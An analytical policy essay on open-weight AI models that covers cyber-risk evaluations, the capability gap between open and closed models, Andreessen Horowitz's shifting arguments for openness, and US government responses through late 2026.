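
Direct tests of open models' ability to attack software have given mixed results. The research group Epoch AI gave Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. This complicates the many-eyes argument even for ordinary software, since attackers can use a public fix to find a flaw before users have installed the fix. Kimi K3 did much worse when the American and British institutes tested it in July. In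 41 tasks it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off.

Some supporters of open models have reconsidered the risk. Lambert (2026) did so in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a series of critical software flaws came to light in October 2026. He wrote that the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize" that month, but thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working".

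Researchers still lack good measurements. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Even a good comparison at release cannot show how much harm will follow, because other people may fine-tune the model later.

The baseline for judging marginal risk also changes as new open models are released. Moonshot said it cut the hacking material so that K3.1 Pro would not extend what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the released version of K3.1 Pro but lower than the version with the hacking material. This is a reasonable use of marginal risk, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total risk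 keeps growing.

### The gap between open and closed models

The risk added by releasing an open model depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of overall ability. Mozilla repeated that figure in September. Other measurements vary by subject and model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days it took open models to reach earlier closed models' scores.

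| Source | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

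A short gap between open and closed models helps the case for openness because researchers can study models close to the most advanced ones and users get a real alternative to closed services. Supporters can also argue that releasing an open model adds little risk when closed models already have similar abilities, but this holds only if criminals can get closed models to help them. If a closed model's safeguards work, an open model of equal ability adds a good deal of risk, even if it comes out several months later.

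AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. That window has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured in hacking for most of 2025. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI did not predict whether open models would match them on the same schedule. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights that summer because of the cyber risk, which lengthened the window.

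People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will use that time better. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate of the hacking risk on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

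### Power and shared failure

The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do. Kapoor and colleagues considered this a serious drawback as people come to rely on AI for information and communication. They valued open models for letting others make different choices. Hartford had defended his uncensored models on similar grounds.

They also warned of monoculture, in which many services depend on the same model and fail in the same way. They compared this to Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that put computers around the world at risk because so many used Intel chips or chips based on Arm's designs. Open models may reduce this danger because developers can adapt them in different ways.

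Open models have given users more choice. In a survey of developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 had open weights. But seven of those eight came from Chinese developers, so much of this use still depends on a small group of companies. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing power.

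Publishing the weights also does not prevent shared failures, since thousands of products built on one downloaded model can inherit the same fault. Open weights give better protection against losing a model altogether, because users can keep running the version they have if the developer closes down or changes its service.

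## How have the firm's argument and governments' responses changed since 2023?

In its published documents, Andreessen Horowitz still maintains that openness makes AI safer, but it now usually puts other arguments for open models first. In 2024 it argued mainly that regulation would hurt startups, and from 2025 mainly that the United States must not lose open-source AI to China. The US government considered limiting open models in 2023, but in 2025 it encouraged them. In the summer of 2026 it considered restricting Chinese open models, but by mid-October it had not banned them.

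### 2024: startups and the California bill

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, July 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech". The founders argued that large companies start small, then use their influence over government to get rules that new competitors cannot meet. Andreessen had made the same point a year earlier with his story of the bootleggers. The argument was mainly about competition, but the founders also tied it to national strength by crediting startups with America's lead in technology. They promised to support or oppose politicians of either party based only on their policies toward startups.

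The firm was already fighting SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have fined a developer 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Wiener wrote to the firm on 1 July to dispute its public criticism, and a16z (2024) replied on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

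The firm quoted Wiener as saying that startups had little to fear because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. He called the firm's warnings about criminal liability misleading. The firm pointed out that developers would have to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, though it conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct.

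The firm's argument about startups was weaker than it sounded. It wrote that their training costs routinely passed $100 million, but its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, and such funding is not usually meant for a single model. It also objected that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost, but it quoted the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 calculations and could name only three existing models above that level. The firm expected the number of such models to grow quickly, and it noted that the bill set no threshold for copies modified in other ways.

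In the last part of the letter, Ramaswamy complained that the bill "privileges closed-source models". Wiener said he had amended it to protect open source. The firm found no such protection, only tax credits, which would need a separate law, and an advisory committee whose guidelines could add to developers' duties.

The dispute over shutdowns mattered more for open models. Wiener said the requirement applied only to models within the developer's control, but the firm read the text as covering every model above the threshold, wherever it was. If the firm was right, nobody could have lawfully published the weights of such a model, because its developer could not shut down other people's copies. In the letter, the firm warned that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism, but it did not raise the problem of published weights.

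The firm said little about safety in the letter. It wrote that governments and the public can evaluate open models more transparently, but it did not repeat its 2023 claim that openness makes them safer. It again argued mainly from competition, saying that with Chinese companies catching up, this was "the worst time" for new burdens.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The firm had wanted the bill to fail, but for a different reason.

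### 2025: marginal risk and the race with China

Federal policy was already moving toward the firm's position. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a policy paper for the firm, dates the change to 2024 and 2025. The Commerce Department's NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and at the end of the Biden administration another Commerce agency left them out of a rule limiting exports of advanced AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that performed about as well as leading ones, and the paper says this persuaded lawmakers that America needed its own open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, included a section on encouraging open models.

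Three weeks later the firm released a podcast about the shift, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025). Its introduction describes a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", which it attributes partly to China's rapid progress. It also criticizes earlier comparisons of open source to nuclear weapons and calls open source "not just ideology, but business strategy". Rivalry with China had become the main argument for policy that favors openness.

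The podcast also discussed the marginal risk argument, which holds that open models add little danger. This claim is compatible with the one Casado made to the Senate in 2023, that openness makes AI safer, but it is more modest and needs less evidence.

The firm also uses the idea in its proposals for federal law. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* calls for any new AI law to define marginal risks clearly and target harms directly, and for the authorities to enforce existing law against people who use AI to break it. Andreessen gave much the same answer to misuse in 2023.

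### April 2026: an answer to Chinese open models

Andreessen's 2023 essay called for no barriers to open source and described Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk. These positions are compatible only if American developers stay ahead in open models, since anyone can publish or download weights. The tension became obvious later. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, naming GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

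The firm had acknowledged the problem in the spring. In a paper dated 28 April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that China was leading in open-source AI and that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They named no survey or sample for the 80% figure in the text, so it is hard to check. It also leaves out developers who use only closed models, and some of the 80% may use American tools too. Citing a study by the firm and OpenRouter, they also wrote that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic, so "all AI use" is probably too broad.

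Their answer is to build more American open models. They want the government to publicly praise open source, consider it fairly when buying software, publish its own AI tools, and pay for shared computing that startups and researchers can use. They also want lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating its development, and to avoid rules that developers of open models cannot follow, such as a requirement to revoke a license.

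Ramaswamy and Perault partly blame American policymakers for China's lead. They argue that talk of licenses and bans after ChatGPT's release made open development look risky, and that this "likely cast a shadow" over it. That is possible, but they offer no example of a developer who chose a closed model for that reason, and the proposals they list never became law. Meta kept releasing Llama models throughout the period. Price and Chinese state support explain China's lead at least as well.

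The paper relies most on rivalry with China, followed closely by competition. It cites research that switching to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025. It makes the many-eyes argument in its history of ordinary software, where that argument is strongest. (It credits the slogan about eyeballs and bugs to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, but Eric Raymond wrote it and named it after him.) On AI, the paper lists safety among the benefits that policymakers should mention, and accepts that bad actors will "inevitably" misuse open tools. It neither repeats nor corrects the 2023 claim that researchers had solved the black-box problem.

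Ben Horowitz had described the rivalry in sharper terms earlier that month. The introduction to a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026) warns that Chinese weights contain "encoded values" that will affect how devices treat subjects from Tiananmen Square to free speech. This warning is in tension with the firm's praise of open models as something anyone can change. Eric Hartford trained a model to stop refusing requests, and an American company can likewise try to train Beijing's censorship out of a Chinese model. But the company would have to notice the censorship first, and subtler influences may be hard to find.

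### The July 2026 dispute

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. By then, some American officials had wanted to act against Chinese open models for a year. They had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who favored light regulation had stopped those plans, but some of them had since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner.

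Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their competition.

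Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face were among the 25 original signatories of a letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but had not directly opposed a ban, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August.

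The signatories began with access, competition and customers' control over their own AI. They then turned to safety and conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that others can make versions that are "difficult to trace or reverse". Casado had left this out in 2023. The signatories still argued that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". In their view, defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outsiders can examine open models and develop safeguards. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

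This is a better safety argument than the one the firm made in 2023, because it allows for the main objection and does not depend on anyone being able to read a model's weights. But, like Andreessen's essay, it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers.

Dario Amodei pressed that point when he replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access and help competition, at least for some uses, but did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense against it would take years. He overstated the signatories' position a little, since they had not claimed that openness necessarily has these effects, but they had given no reason to think it would favor defenders in biology.

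Amodei said that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testing would provide evidence on the disputed question of safety before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Amodei accepted that testing would need China's cooperation to work fully.

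Two days after the letter appeared, the firm released *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview with Horowitz. Its introduction gives his view that open source is "critical for security, innovation, and competition", and raises the question of what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate AI. The firm therefore still counted security among its reasons for supporting open source three years after the Senate statements. The concession in the letter is new, but it is weak evidence that the firm's own view had changed, because 24 other organizations also signed the letter.

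### What Washington decided

The White House chose not to restrict open models for now. Under a framework it settled in early August, companies can volunteer their closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face the government's tests.

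Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, so the exemption for open models mostly covers Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought it might help Chinese companies. He had also warned that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research.

US officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers, but they backed off after the industry protested and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarized New York Times reporting. But a ban was still under consideration in late August (Hess 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). By mid-October, the government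 had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

### The House chairs' report

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their findings match much of what the firm had written in April. The chairs found that American companies adopt Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at that price. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

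They attributed China's lead instead to the heavy losses that Chinese developers sustain with state funds and subsidized computing, and to the copying of American models through fraudulent accounts. They compared the situation to that of Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. They wrote that a model is harder to trace than equipment because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

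The chairs also went further than the firm on restrictions. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Ramaswamy and Perault had urged lawmakers to "ban the bans" on open-source tools, with no exception for Chinese ones. If the federal government adopts the chairs' restrictions, the firm will have to decide whether it opposes bans on all open-source tools or only on American ones.

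Building American models would address the fear of dependence better than the fear of misuse. The chairs wrote that anyone can strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cited public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers could use an equally capable American open-weight model the same way, unless its developer found a way to keep them from removing its safeguards. Hedlin accounts for this in his proposal by asking for American open models that are also safer.

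### The firm's financial interest

Critics have long said that the firm's investments shape its view of regulation, and in 2026 they said the same of nearly everyone involved. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the July dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. Most supporters of the letter had business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Anthropic was accused of having a business interest in restricting those models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

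Andreessen Horowitz discloses its interest when it writes to governments. It told Wiener in 2024 that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and was a leading investor in open-source developers. It made a similar disclosure in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness*, its December 2025 response to a federal request for science policy ideas, and asked that federal policy "prioritize tech startups", the kind of company it invests in.

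The firm cites its investing experience in reply. It told Wiener that working closely with founders had given it "keen insight" into AI, and it rejected his description of its staff as fearmongers. That experience has surely taught it what startups pay for computing and lawyers, but it is less help in judging whether a published model will make it easier to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The firm has offered governments little evidence of its own on those questions.
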